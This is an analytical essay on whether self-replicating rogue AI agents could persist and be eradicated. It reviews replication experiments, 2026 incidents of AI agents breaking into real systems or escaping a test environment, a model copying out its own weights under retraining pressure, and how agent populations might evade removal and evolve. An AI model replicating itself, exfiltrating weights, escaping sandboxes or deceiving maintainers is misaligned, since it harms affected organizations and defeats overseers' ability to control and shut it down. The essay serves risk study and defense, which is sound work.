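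Claude models improved only at the steps after the break-in. Even Opus 4 took control of the target every time, but it then usually failed to transfer the model or get it running. The study is therefore good evidence that models have become much better at installing other models. It provides little evidence about whether they have become better at breaking in, because the targets were too easy to separate a good attacker from a mediocre one.

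The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 also can't serve as a copying rate for a rogue population, because Opus 4.6 leaves behind a less capable Qwen model that has to make the next copy itself. The relevant rates are those for the Qwen models, which copied themselves.

Whether to count refusals depends on how an agent gets loose. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs on the first target. Such refusals would help if the model escaped by accident with its safety training intact. But anyone deliberately releasing an open-weight model as an agent can remove that training first, so the higher rates, which exclude refusals, are a better guide to deliberate releases.

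Palisade then tested whether the copies could copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs against the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the third. The later targets had different weaknesses, so the success rate may have fallen because they were harder, not because the copies were worse. The researchers started each stage from a copy that had worked. Without that help, and with one attempt per stage, only about one run in a thousand would have succeeded against all three targets.

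In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself with almost no help from a rented machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Researchers launched only the first copy, and each copy launched the next. A single run gives no success rate, but it shows that the process can work between separate cloud companies across the public internet.

Each copy takes about 54 minutes to make. If every copy made another each hour, one would become 4,096 in 12 hours. This is an upper limit because it assumes that no attempt fails, nobody removes any copies, and suitable machines never run out.

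The supply of suitable machines is probably the main constraint. Palisade's smaller models each needed a data-centre chip, and few internet-accessible servers have one. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack, whereas a rogue agent would have to find its own targets. They think this search is the most likely bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test it.

A rough calculation shows how much an agent's survival depends on how often it finds suitable servers. Palisade's paper gives ten days as the median time a company takes to detect an intruder. If defenders removed each copy on the tenth day, and a copy succeeded against one in three of the suitable servers it found, it would need to find three in those ten days to replace itself. At the 6 per cent success rate from the end of the chain, it would need to find about 17. An agent that found suitable servers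 every day would easily outpace such defenders, while one that found them once a month would soon die out.

### Worms that use other people's hardware

The worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described in June 2026 avoids paying for computing by running its AI models on the graphics chips of the computers it has infected. It uses the models to work out how to infect more computers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the result "a persistent, self-sufficient virus" in *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter about AI research.

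"Self-sufficient" here means that the worm needs no paid account with a model company. This is an advance towards persistence, because the worm has no bill to pay and a model company can't stop it by closing its account. But the worm would still disappear if people cleaned machines faster than it infected them. The researchers kept the worm on an isolated network and withheld some details of how it worked to prevent misuse. Withholding those details also makes the results harder for others to check.

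In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether a replicator could manage with much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman split the task into finding a device, gaining the right to run programs on it, transferring the model, getting the model to run, and repeating the process from that device. They were most interested in getting the model to run, because household devices vary widely and ordinary malware carries instructions for only a few types.

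According to *Claude团队又搞事* (roughly, "Claude's team is at it again", 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the nine-billion-parameter model that succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, from small hobbyist boards to gaming computers, was installing a different model with eight billion parameters. So this experiment too tested whether an AI could install a model, and tested self-replication only indirectly.

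For the full sequence, Zhou and Freeman used GLM-5.2, a much more capable open-weight model. They gave it an isolated network of eight machines and told it to spread the eight-billion-parameter model. It reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the fifth, an impressive result for installing and spreading the model.

The agents could get in easily, however, because the machines were imitation Android devices that required no authentication, as Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* ("Artificial intelligence as a household virus") points out. Zhou and Freeman say plainly that they simplified the tests.

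GLM-5.2 also stayed on its separate server throughout, and the models it left behind were too weak to continue alone, so switching off that server would have ended the outbreak. Anthropic's warning that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off therefore applies to a future replicator whose small model can do what GLM-5.2 did.

Cheap hardware would also make each generation much slower. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a complete copy on data-centre chips. Anthropic estimated that getting even the smaller of two models running on television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours, Centrum.cz reports. A small model also failed at more than half of its set-ups when it had no notes from earlier attempts. An owner who unplugs the box every night might interrupt even the fastest set-up.

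### How soft the targets were

The most common criticism of these tests is that real networks are better defended. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who thinks large models are too noisy to spread unnoticed, said Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He still thought the research was valuable, and that it was probably the first demonstration of an AI model breaking into a server to install a copy of itself.

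Palisade's paper acknowledges that each target had one simple weakness and none of the layers of protection a company would normally add. It also acknowledges that each target held the password the agent needed next, which real websites rarely do. The researchers respond that their contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that AI models are getting better at break-ins anyway.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give good support for that reply in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and found that it could build complete, working attacks on software without human help. Its safeguards against misuse failed in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu AI, so they have an interest in saying that its model is dangerous. But the US government's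 Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability in its own assessment, published twelve days earlier.

Even so, one model attacking well-defended software in tests and another copying itself in different tests doesn't show that any single agent can do both. GLM-5.3 probably needs data-centre hardware, as its predecessor did, so there would be few places it could run. Defenders are also using these abilities. Fasano and colleagues report that organizations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

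O'Reilly's criticism is much weaker against the Anthropic tests, because many household devices are as poorly secured as the ones tested. Some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the same kind of unsecured way in that Zhou and Freeman left open, according to Centrum.cz, and the Kimwolf botnet grew by exploiting them. A test on unsecured imitation devices is an unrealistic model of an office network, but a reasonable one of the neglected networks where a rogue population would be most likely to last.

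The better objection to Anthropic's tests is that imitations leave out the conditions of real households. Real devices are spread across different homes, lose power, run out of memory and have slow connections. Anthropic stressed that it had not shown an AI system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. Ciaran Martin, who suspected the company of exaggerating, said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis, Geo News reports.

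### Whether agents replicate without instructions

In all of these trials, a person told the agent to spread. Palisade's paper measures only whether agents are able to replicate, not whether they are inclined to. The evidence on inclination is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its tests by the end of 2025, even as the models became much better at the tasks.

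Other researchers have induced such attempts. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled setting, it then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when their work came under pressure. Palisade's paper cites both studies and concludes that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate, which seems right, since the attempts depended on circumstances the experimenters had set up.

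This is reassuring about accidental replication, but the inclination to multiply has to arise only once for a population to last. In Palisade's chain across four machines, each copy passed the original instruction on to the next. If someone tells an agent to multiply, it can pass that instruction to its copies along with its files, so none of its descendants has to come up with the idea.

### What survived the break-ins of 2026

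AI agents got into real organizations' computers several times in 2026. The main test of persistence is whether anything kept running after its operator decided to stop it.

Anthropic reported in the spring that a preview version of Mythos had escaped from a restricted test environment, reached the internet and sent a message to a researcher's phone. Futurism was suspicious of the claim and treated it as advertising. Even if the claim is true, the model did not transfer its weights or leave behind a copy of itself.

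The July attack on Hugging Face was far more serious. OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies (two, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Discloses Hacking Incidents Amid Alarm Over OpenAI Autonomous Cyberattacks*), and OpenAI failed to notice the attack for days. Once the company shut the runs down, the shutdown worked, and no report up to early December describes an agent that carried on afterward.

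OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three in which its models had broken into real organizations, using only basic methods. Each model had been told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a network, and that the network was simulated and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests, the models did have internet access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

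Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of the three cases. This is the company's account of its own records, but it fits the models' task, because a copy on another machine would not have helped them find the information. Anthropic found these cases only in a later review, which is more worrying. If one of the models had left a working agent on an outside machine, that agent could have run until the review, or longer, without anyone deciding to stop it.

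Malicious code can also outlast a test. In a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tricked a software maintainer into approving such code. Ending the trial stops the agent, but approved code can stay in a program and do harm for a long time, until somebody removes it. The code can't plan or adapt, though, and unless it launches a new agent, it is ordinary malware.

As far as anyone has reported, the weights of the OpenAI and Anthropic models behind these break-ins stayed on computers that the developer or its partners controlled. An agent run this way stops when somebody shuts the model down there, however many outside machines it has reached. The models that have copied themselves in laboratories are weaker open-weight ones, which can't be shut down from one place, and so far they have broken into only prepared targets. GLM-5.3 suggests that agents able to break into real companies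 may not always be so easy to turn off.

A powerful closed model might also hide inside the company that built it. METR, a testing organization, examined this possibility in spring 2026, and according to Wiblin, its work showed that AIs acting without permission inside an AI company were no longer a purely theoretical concern. But David Rein, who looked for weaknesses at Anthropic, found the models "comically bad" at parts of the job, including keeping secrets from the AIs that monitored them. Agents this bad at hiding would probably not survive long once staff looked for them.

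### How far agents have got at each stage

To persist, an agent has to copy itself, get machines to run on, pay for them or avoid paying, and survive people's efforts to remove it. There is much stronger evidence that agents can do the early steps than the later ones.

| Stage | In laboratories | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Shown repeatedly with open-weight models | No confirmed case of a rogue agent doing it |
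| Gaining machines | Shown against weak or unlocked targets | Shown in break-ins, but no agent is known to have moved in |
| Paying, or avoiding payment | Shown for hijacked chips on an isolated network | A few agents have reported income, with people's help |
| Surviving removal | Tested only in parts, with poor results | Not shown |

O'Reilly said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had used a locally run language model to spread malware in the wild. In October, Anthropic said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed yet, according to the Financial Express article *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. No cases have been confirmed since.

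Whether a population can become endemic depends on the last row of the table, which has been studied the least. Palisade's targets had no defenders. Its researchers stopped the four-machine chain while the final copy was still working, so they learned that it could continue but not how long it would have lasted. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that Anthropic removed some security steps from its network. A more useful trial would put copies on a closed network with an ordinary security team and measure how many remained after a month. This would give a first estimate of the removal rate for AI agents, which for now has to be estimated from botnets.

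AI companies have fewer formal reasons to run replication trials than they once did. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger protections. It later became only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version leaves it out of those thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. Palisade's paper records both changes, which came as scores on replication tests were rising steeply.

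Researchers have studied text-file replicators even less. The Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic trials all involved moving a model's weights. A text-file replicator could skip most of the steps at which Palisade's agents failed, but it would need an account that keeps working and money to pay the host. The only evidence on whether agents can manage this comes from RepliBench's separate tasks and a few people's stories about what their agents earned.

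## Whether a self-spreading population can be eradicated

Nobody has yet tried to remove a population of rogue agents, so the best evidence comes from attempts to eradicate worms, botnets, diseases and invasive species. A few succeeded completely. Many more greatly reduced the population and then stalled, often for similar reasons.

### Conficker, a worm that outlived its owners' interest

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, is probably the closest precedent. Companies and researchers soon blocked most of the internet addresses its makers used to send it instructions, and the makers eventually abandoned it. The worm kept spreading anyway, and in a typical country infections peaked only around the end of 2010.

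*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the decline in infections in 62 countries. The researchers could detect infected computers because these kept trying to contact the blocked addresses, which defenders now ran. After six years, nearly a million computers were still infected. Infections fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, and by only a little over 50 per cent even in the fastest. If the median rate continued, a million infections would take about 30 years to disappear.

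Just before Conficker appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but a third of all computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the vulnerable versions of Windows did, which suggests that owners of infected machines were slower than average to replace their computers.

Six of the countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres that told internet providers which customers had infections and helped those customers clean up. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster there (p = 0.54; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time). With so few countries, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. The providers may also have ignored a worm that no longer seemed dangerous. That would have been a mistake, since 15 per cent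 of the addresses in a newer, more harmful botnet also appeared in the Conficker data, or 6 per cent on a stricter day-by-day comparison.

Finland did much better. Its telecoms regulator, national computer security team and main internet providers had run a joint system for reporting and cleaning up infections since 2005, and its infection rates stayed low for years. This is good evidence that infections can be controlled, but Finland has had to keep the system running.

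Like Conficker, rogue agents would have no owner. But Conficker did little except spread once its makers lost contact with it, because it depended on them for instructions. An AI agent plans for itself, so cutting it off from whoever launched it would not make it idle.

### Mirai and the quarantine trial

Mirai, the botnet of hijacked cameras and routers, proved much easier to clear from homes. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with a European internet provider that had several million customers. When a monitoring service reported a Mirai infection, the researchers randomly assigned the customer to one of three groups. The provider cut the first group off from almost all of the internet until they fixed the problem or said they had, emailed the second group, and told the third nothing for two weeks. The researchers also tracked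 the provider's business customers, who received no warnings.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business network, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine clearly helped, and email made no visible difference. But three-quarters of the infections in the control group also went away, even though nobody had told the owners. This is probably mainly because Mirai did not survive a reboot, so people unknowingly removed it whenever they unplugged an infected device. Businesses tend to leave equipment running, which may be why their infections lasted longer.

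The removal rate of 0.18 a day in the earlier worked example comes from the 92 per cent figure. The control group's figure gives a rate of about 0.10 a day, so more than half of that removal might have happened without the quarantine. At 0.10 a day, a population that doubled every five days when unopposed would survive at about 30 per cent of carrying capacity.

A rogue agent that restarted with its host device would escape most of this accidental cleaning. Ordinary malware can already restart this way. SC Media's *New Tengu botnet uses hardware watchdog for advanced persistence* (2026) describes a descendant of Mirai that comes back after a reboot and resists attempts to stop it. The 2019 result is therefore a generous estimate of how fast defenders would remove rogue agents from household devices.

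Çetin and colleagues could not explain why so few devices were reinfected with Mirai. Only 5 of 97 customers in an earlier quarantine group had another infection in the following five months. Yet when the researchers rebooted vulnerable devices in a laboratory and reconnected them to the internet, most were reinfected within an hour, and a router was reinfected in less than two minutes. Some customers had presumably made lasting changes, though about a third of those in quarantine reported running antivirus software on their PCs, which can't remove malware from a camera. Until someone explains the low reinfection rate, it would be unwise to assume that other malware would return as rarely.

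The trial also tested only infections the provider knew about. On a typical day, the monitoring service picked up about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' best sensor detected. A long-lasting infection would probably have appeared in the service's reports eventually, but the provider could not act on it until then.

### Botnets whose owners rebuilt them

Police usually fight a botnet by seizing the servers that send out its instructions and, if they can, arresting its operators. In the 2021 operation against Emotet, German police also used the seized servers to send infected computers an update that deleted the malware. Few defenders have had a removal tool with such reach. But as *Personality Self-Replicators* notes, Emotet was spreading again within a year. Some of its operators were still free and had kept the code, and they rebuilt it using machines that another botnet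 had already infected.

Kimwolf, the network of hijacked television boxes, has been even harder to suppress. KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that its operators launched it from an older botnet, Aisuru, in October 2025. (A DDoS attack floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working.) By December it had about 1.8 million devices, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*.

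In early January 2026 the security company Synthient disclosed the weakness that let Kimwolf spread quickly. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied its approach and competed for the same devices. One of them, JackSkid, averaged more than 150,000 victims a day in the first half of March, according to The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026). The article also says the network company Lumen had by then blocked nearly 1,000 of the servers that controlled Aisuru and Kimwolf.

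On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and a fourth botnet. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that the four had hijacked more than three million devices in total, and that about 20 companies and organizations helped the authorities. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026).

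By then a new version of Kimwolf had been running for months. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it on 3 February and says the developers had changed it in direct response to server takedowns in December. The takedowns therefore gave defenders an advantage of about two months at most. Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV : Kimwolf renaît avec une méthode d'attaque inédite* (2026) ("Android TV boxes: Kimwolf is reborn with a new method of attack") explains that the new version finds its servers through a directory that no company controls, so police have nobody to serve with a court order. Unit 42's researchers don't know whether the original operators built the new version or somebody else used the name.

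The operation's wider effect is hard to judge. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) says law enforcement has had some effect and attacks have become less frequent but more intense. *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (CNews, 2026), a Russian article based on material from the security company StormWall, says the takedown brought no improvement in Russia. StormWall sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress that they continue.

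Seizing control servers also leaves the devices infected, or at least open to the next attacker. Cleaning them directly is better where it is practical. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that US authorities removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers in November 2026. Doing the same for three million devices in people's homes would take far more work, and US authorities have no legal power to do it in most countries.

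A rogue population would have no operator for the police to arrest, but also nobody to rebuild it the way people rebuilt Emotet.

### Diseases and invasive species

Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. Smallpox caused an obvious rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it instead of everyone in the country. No animal carried the virus, and the vaccine tolerated heat and gave lasting protection.

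Rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease, was declared eradicated in 2011. Buffalo and other wild animals could catch it too, which might have made eradication impossible. But the virus didn't persist in them for long without cattle, so it died out once enough cattle were vaccinated.

A similar effort against malaria failed. The World Health Organization began a global eradication programme in 1955 and gave up that goal in 1969. The programme eliminated malaria from many countries, but elsewhere mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT, many people carried the parasite without feeling ill, and donors lost patience. Sri Lanka had fewer than 20 recorded cases in 1963 and cut back its spraying. By the end of the decade it had hundreds of thousands of cases a year.

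Removing invasive species has worked best on islands. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reported in its 2023 assessment of invasive alien species that 88 per cent of about 1,550 eradication attempts on nearly 1,000 islands had succeeded. The sea keeps new rats or goats from arriving, and a team can often treat a whole island in one season. According to the same assessment, eradication works mainly against small, slow-spreading populations in isolated places.

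Plants on a mainland are much harder to remove. US officials have been fighting witchweed, a parasite of maize, in North and South Carolina since the 1950s. They have cleared more than 99 per cent of the affected land but still can't stop, because the seeds can survive in the soil for more than a decade.

The open internet is more like a mainland, since rogue agents removed from one network can return from another. A company's internal network can be more like an island if its staff control what enters. Defenders could therefore clear many individual networks and keep them clear, even if they never cleared the whole internet.

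### The conditions for success

Rogue agents do poorly on four criteria for judging whether a disease is a good candidate for eradication. Dowdle's paper on disease eradication gives the three main ones: a practical test finds infections, an intervention stops transmission, and the germ depends on humans and can't persist in animals or the environment. In *Eradication versus control* (2004), the economist Scott Barrett adds the problem of paying for the last cases.

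| Condition | Smallpox | Malaria | Conficker | Rogue agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders can find the cases | Yes, by the rash | Often not, since many carriers feel well | Yes, infected machines contacted the defenders | Sometimes, for large models; rarely, for text files |
| No hidden reservoir | Met | Not met, because of carriers without symptoms | Not met, because of neglected computers | Not met, because of neglected devices and stored files |
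| A tool works everywhere | Yes, the vaccine | No, mosquitoes became resistant | Partly, since many people never installed the patch | None yet |
| Somebody pays to finish | Yes | No, funding fell | Rarely, once the worm seemed harmless | Doubtful |

Conficker was unusually easy to count because infected machines kept connecting to addresses that the defenders owned. A rogue agent has no reason to contact defenders, and a quiet text-file replicator would be especially hard to notice.

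Proving that none are left is even harder. If investigators checked three million randomly chosen devices and found no rogue agents, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one device in a million hosts one. If 20 billion devices are online, as many as 20,000 could still be infected. Smallpox officials had a similar problem and offered a reward for reports of new cases, but anybody could recognise the smallpox rash, and rogue agents would probably be harder to spot.

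Rogue agents could have two kinds of reservoir. Copies might keep running on neglected networks, as Conficker did, and reinfect cleaner ones. Other copies might sit unused on a backup disk or a website. Mirai's source code leaked in 2016, and people were still making new botnets from it ten years later. Poireault (2026) reports one in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*. Using more than four years of data, *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?* found that Mirai's descendants were still among the dominant malware families on connected devices.

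A stored file is less dangerous than a witchweed seed in that it can't become active by itself. A person has to run it, or an automatic process has to restore it. But people have restarted malware many times, and some hobbyists would like to release self-replicating agents.

No single patch would work everywhere against an agent that can look for a different weakness in each machine. Defenders also have to expect resistance to develop much faster than the years it took in mosquitoes. Kimwolf's developers needed about two months, and a capable agent might change its approach within hours.

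The nearest thing to a vaccine would be a change that no copy could avoid, such as the company that runs the copies' model refusing to serve them. That might work very well against text-file replicators that all depend on one model, but it wouldn't affect an agent that carries its own model.

Barrett points out that eradicating a disease is expensive, and the last cases are usually the most expensive to find, but afterwards everyone can stop paying for control. The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million, and by the usual estimate the world now saves more than $1 billion a year. Eradicating rogue agents would bring no such saving if somebody could restart the population from a stored copy, because governments and companies would still have to pay people to watch for them. In that case, it would usually make more sense to spend the money on keeping their numbers low.

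Barrett also describes eradication as a weakest-link problem, because one country that fails to eliminate a disease can undo everyone else's work. A country that earns money by renting chips to anonymous customers might have little interest in removing the last few rogue agents.

Good incentives can help with the last cases. In the 1980s, Britain eradicated the coypu, a large South American rodent that damaged riverbanks in eastern England. Trappers who caught the last coypu would put themselves out of work, so the government promised them a large bonus for finishing early. An internet provider has the opposite incentive, because it pays to clean up infected devices while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom those devices might have attacked.

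### The tools on offer

Quarantines by internet providers have the best evidence behind them. They would be most useful against agents on household devices, which most other measures can't reach. But providers don't like them. In the Mirai trial, about half of the quarantined customers phoned the help desk. Some said they could not work, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts.

Sending more warnings is cheaper than quarantining customers, but customers routinely ignore them, according to an earlier study by Çetin, Altena and colleagues. A provider in that study imposed 1,736 quarantines on 1,208 customers within seven months, so one quarantine was not always enough. Governments would probably have to require quarantines or help pay for them.

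Rules against default passwords work more slowly, by making new devices harder to hijack. Britain banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices in 2024. Clubic reports that from December 2027 the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply security fixes throughout a product's stated lifetime.

These rules should gradually reduce the number of machines open to rogue agents. But if devices last five years on average and people discard them at a constant rate, about 14 per cent of those now in use would still be online in ten years. Neglected devices may last longer, as infected Windows computers did. Password rules would also have done little to stop Kimwolf, which spread through a different weakness.

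Identity checks on people who rent computing power would limit agents that pay their own way. Sellers who skip these checks are a smaller obstacle to control than to eradication. If sellers with 90 per cent of the world's rentable chips checked their customers properly, paying agents would have to fit into the remaining 10 per cent, even if the sellers of that remainder never checked anyone. Hosts could also watch for servers that call AI models frequently and examine those for signs of danger, as *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests.

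Model companies can act faster than anyone else because they don't need help from the owners of the machines. But they would have to share information quickly, since an agent blocked by one company might switch to another company's model within minutes. The essay also suggests that internet providers and the companies that deliver web content might filter the agents' traffic.

The essay also suggests that payment firms ask for stronger proof of identity when an account seems to belong to an agent. In cryptocurrency, the companies that issue the main dollar-linked tokens can freeze them. No company can freeze bitcoin or ether, but an exchange can refuse to convert them into ordinary money. Payment records also help police find human operators, as they did in the Kimwolf case. They would be less useful against an agent with no operator, though they might help trace the person who first funded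 it.

An agent on a rented server would face most of these controls, but a replicator that carries its own model weights and runs on hijacked television boxes would avoid nearly all of them. Only the internet provider, the manufacturer and the owner could do much about such a replicator, and these are the parties that have shown the least interest in cleaning up ordinary malware.

### Where the comparison with diseases breaks down

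Software is in some ways much easier to protect than people, because a manufacturer can send one update to millions of devices overnight, while a health service has to vaccinate every child separately. Asghari and colleagues call automatic updates and clean-ups some of the strongest tools available. They found that countries with high rates of software piracy had peak Conficker infections 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates, other things being equal. One likely reason is that people with pirated copies of Windows often turned updates off. The researchers recommend sending security updates to everyone, including people who haven't paid for the software.

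But updates can reach only devices whose makers still support them, which leaves out many cheap television boxes. Authorities could ask internet providers to disconnect these boxes, but the owners would probably object to losing a working television service because of a problem they couldn't see.

Stored copies make software harder to eradicate than smallpox. Only two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold known stocks of the smallpox virus, but nobody can know how many copies of an agent's files exist.

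Rogue agents also leave defenders less time to respond. A person with smallpox took about two weeks to infect others, so health workers who learned of a case often had time to vaccinate the people nearby. Palisade Research's agents needed less than an hour to copy themselves on suitable hardware. Replicators on household devices would probably take days, which would give defenders a chance to contain a small outbreak if they had already agreed who should act.

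Full eradication seems unlikely as long as people can freely copy the AI's files. Eliminating every running copy is more plausible, at least before a population becomes established on neglected networks, and experience with invasive species supports acting while the population is small. A later release from stored files would start small again, and defenders would already have those files to study.

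Rogue agents might then resemble measles in a well-vaccinated country, where travellers bring the virus in every year but each outbreak soon dies out.

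## Whether selection would make the agents milder or more dangerous

Measles is easier to control than many diseases because the virus barely changes. The vaccine made from a virus that researchers collected in 1954 still works, whereas manufacturers have to update the influenza vaccine every year. Rogue agents might be more like influenza, because they can edit the files that define them. Even if their number stayed steady, the agents running one year could be quite different from those running the year before.

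### How agents that edit their own files could evolve

Natural selection happens whenever copies differ, pass on their differences and leave more or fewer descendants as a result. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, a text-file replicator can mutate just by adding something to its personality files or history. Later copies inherit the addition. If it helps them find money or avoid notice, more of the population will soon have it.

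An agent can spread whether or not its personality is in some sense fake. The essay compares agents to chain letters, which can spread widely even if everything in them is false. An agent might spread because it plans well, is good at acquiring resources, or just tries more often. The essay therefore predicts that agents will become both better at copying themselves and more inclined to do so.

The agents' inclination to copy themselves could change quickly. Suppose all agents last four weeks on average. Out of every 100, 99 make one copy in that time, and one has a note with instructions to copy itself every week. As long as there is plenty of room, agents with the note will make up half the population after about six weeks.

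Biological mutations are random, and most are useless or harmful, but an agent can look at what went wrong and choose a change it expects to help. According to the essay, these replicators can also change a lot and still function, and they have no sharp boundaries between species. One agent could paste in a useful paragraph from another with which it shares no ancestor.

But an agent can be wrong about why it succeeded. If it survived a clean-up by luck, it may record a pointless precaution and pass it on. Researchers at KAUST, a Saudi university, had a related problem with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an AI agent that improves by rewriting its own code. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision* reports that an agent with high test scores may produce weaker descendants than one with lower scores. The researchers therefore judged each agent by all of its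 descendants. Natural selection would also favor agents whose descendants do well, but it would work more slowly, and many families of rogue agents would probably die out along the way.

### Anthropic's test of notes passed between generations

Anthropic tested this kind of inheritance in its October 2026 study of household devices. Copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, read notes that earlier copies had left. By the fifth generation their success rate had risen from 45 to 84 per cent, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The article compares this to the theory of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

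The model was the same throughout, so the notes presumably made the difference. But the result is better evidence of inheritance than of selection. Notes can improve as each reader adds a tip, even if every copy survives and none has more descendants than another. Digital Trends doesn't report how many attempts the two percentages come from, so it is hard to tell how precise they are.

Even so, a gain of this size could keep a population from dying out. In the earlier worked example, the 14-day clean-up drove the population to extinction because each copy made only 0.77 successors. If notes raised the number of working copies in the same proportion as in the test, each copy would make about 1.44 successors, and the population would settle at around 30 per cent of carrying capacity with no change in the model or the defenders.

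That assumes the notes stay useful. A tip about one kind of television box may be worthless on another, and a software update can make good advice misleading.

Agents could also pass notes to copies other than their descendants. Digital Trends points out that OpenAI's agents left notes for one another during the attack on Hugging Face. If a rogue population had a shared notice board, a lesson from one machine could reach every copy within minutes. Defenders who found the board could also read it, or post bad advice to mislead the agents.

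### When harm helps a parasite spread

Many people assume that parasites become milder over time, because a parasite that kills its host has nowhere to live. In *Coevolution of hosts and parasites* (1982), Roy Anderson and Robert May argued that this happens only under certain conditions. They started from a disease's reproduction number, R₀:

R₀ = βH/(μ + α + ν)

H is the number of hosts, and β is how easily an infected host infects another. The denominator contains the rates at which infections end because the host dies of something else (μ), dies of the disease (α) or recovers (ν). If the harm brought the parasite no benefit, a parasite with α close to zero would do best. But a parasite often can't multiply enough to spread well without damaging its host, so β tends to rise with α. Hosts may also take longer to recover from a harmful strain. The most successful parasite can therefore be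 fairly harmful.

Their evidence came from myxoma, a virus that Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years the most common strains were milder, but still killed between 70 and 95 per cent. These strains spread best because the original killed rabbits so fast that mosquitoes had little time to pick it up, while rabbits with the mildest strains soon recovered and had little virus in their skin. The rabbits later evolved some resistance, and viruses collected in the 1990s were again extremely dangerous to rabbits without that resistance.

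For rogue agents, α would be the rate at which people remove copies because of the harm the copies do. An agent that empties bank accounts can pay for more copies, but it also attracts the police. Suppose a reckless type of agent makes 0.6 copies a day while machines are plentiful and loses 30 per cent of its copies a day, whereas a careful type makes 0.2 copies a day and loses 5 per cent.

| Situation | Reckless type | Careful type | Which type wins |
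|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free machines | Grows at 0.30 a day | Grows at 0.15 a day | Reckless |
| Few free machines | 2 successors per copy if there were room | 4 successors per copy if there were room | Careful |
| Few free machines, and defenders also remove 10% of all copies a day at random | 1.5 successors | 1.33 successors | Reckless |

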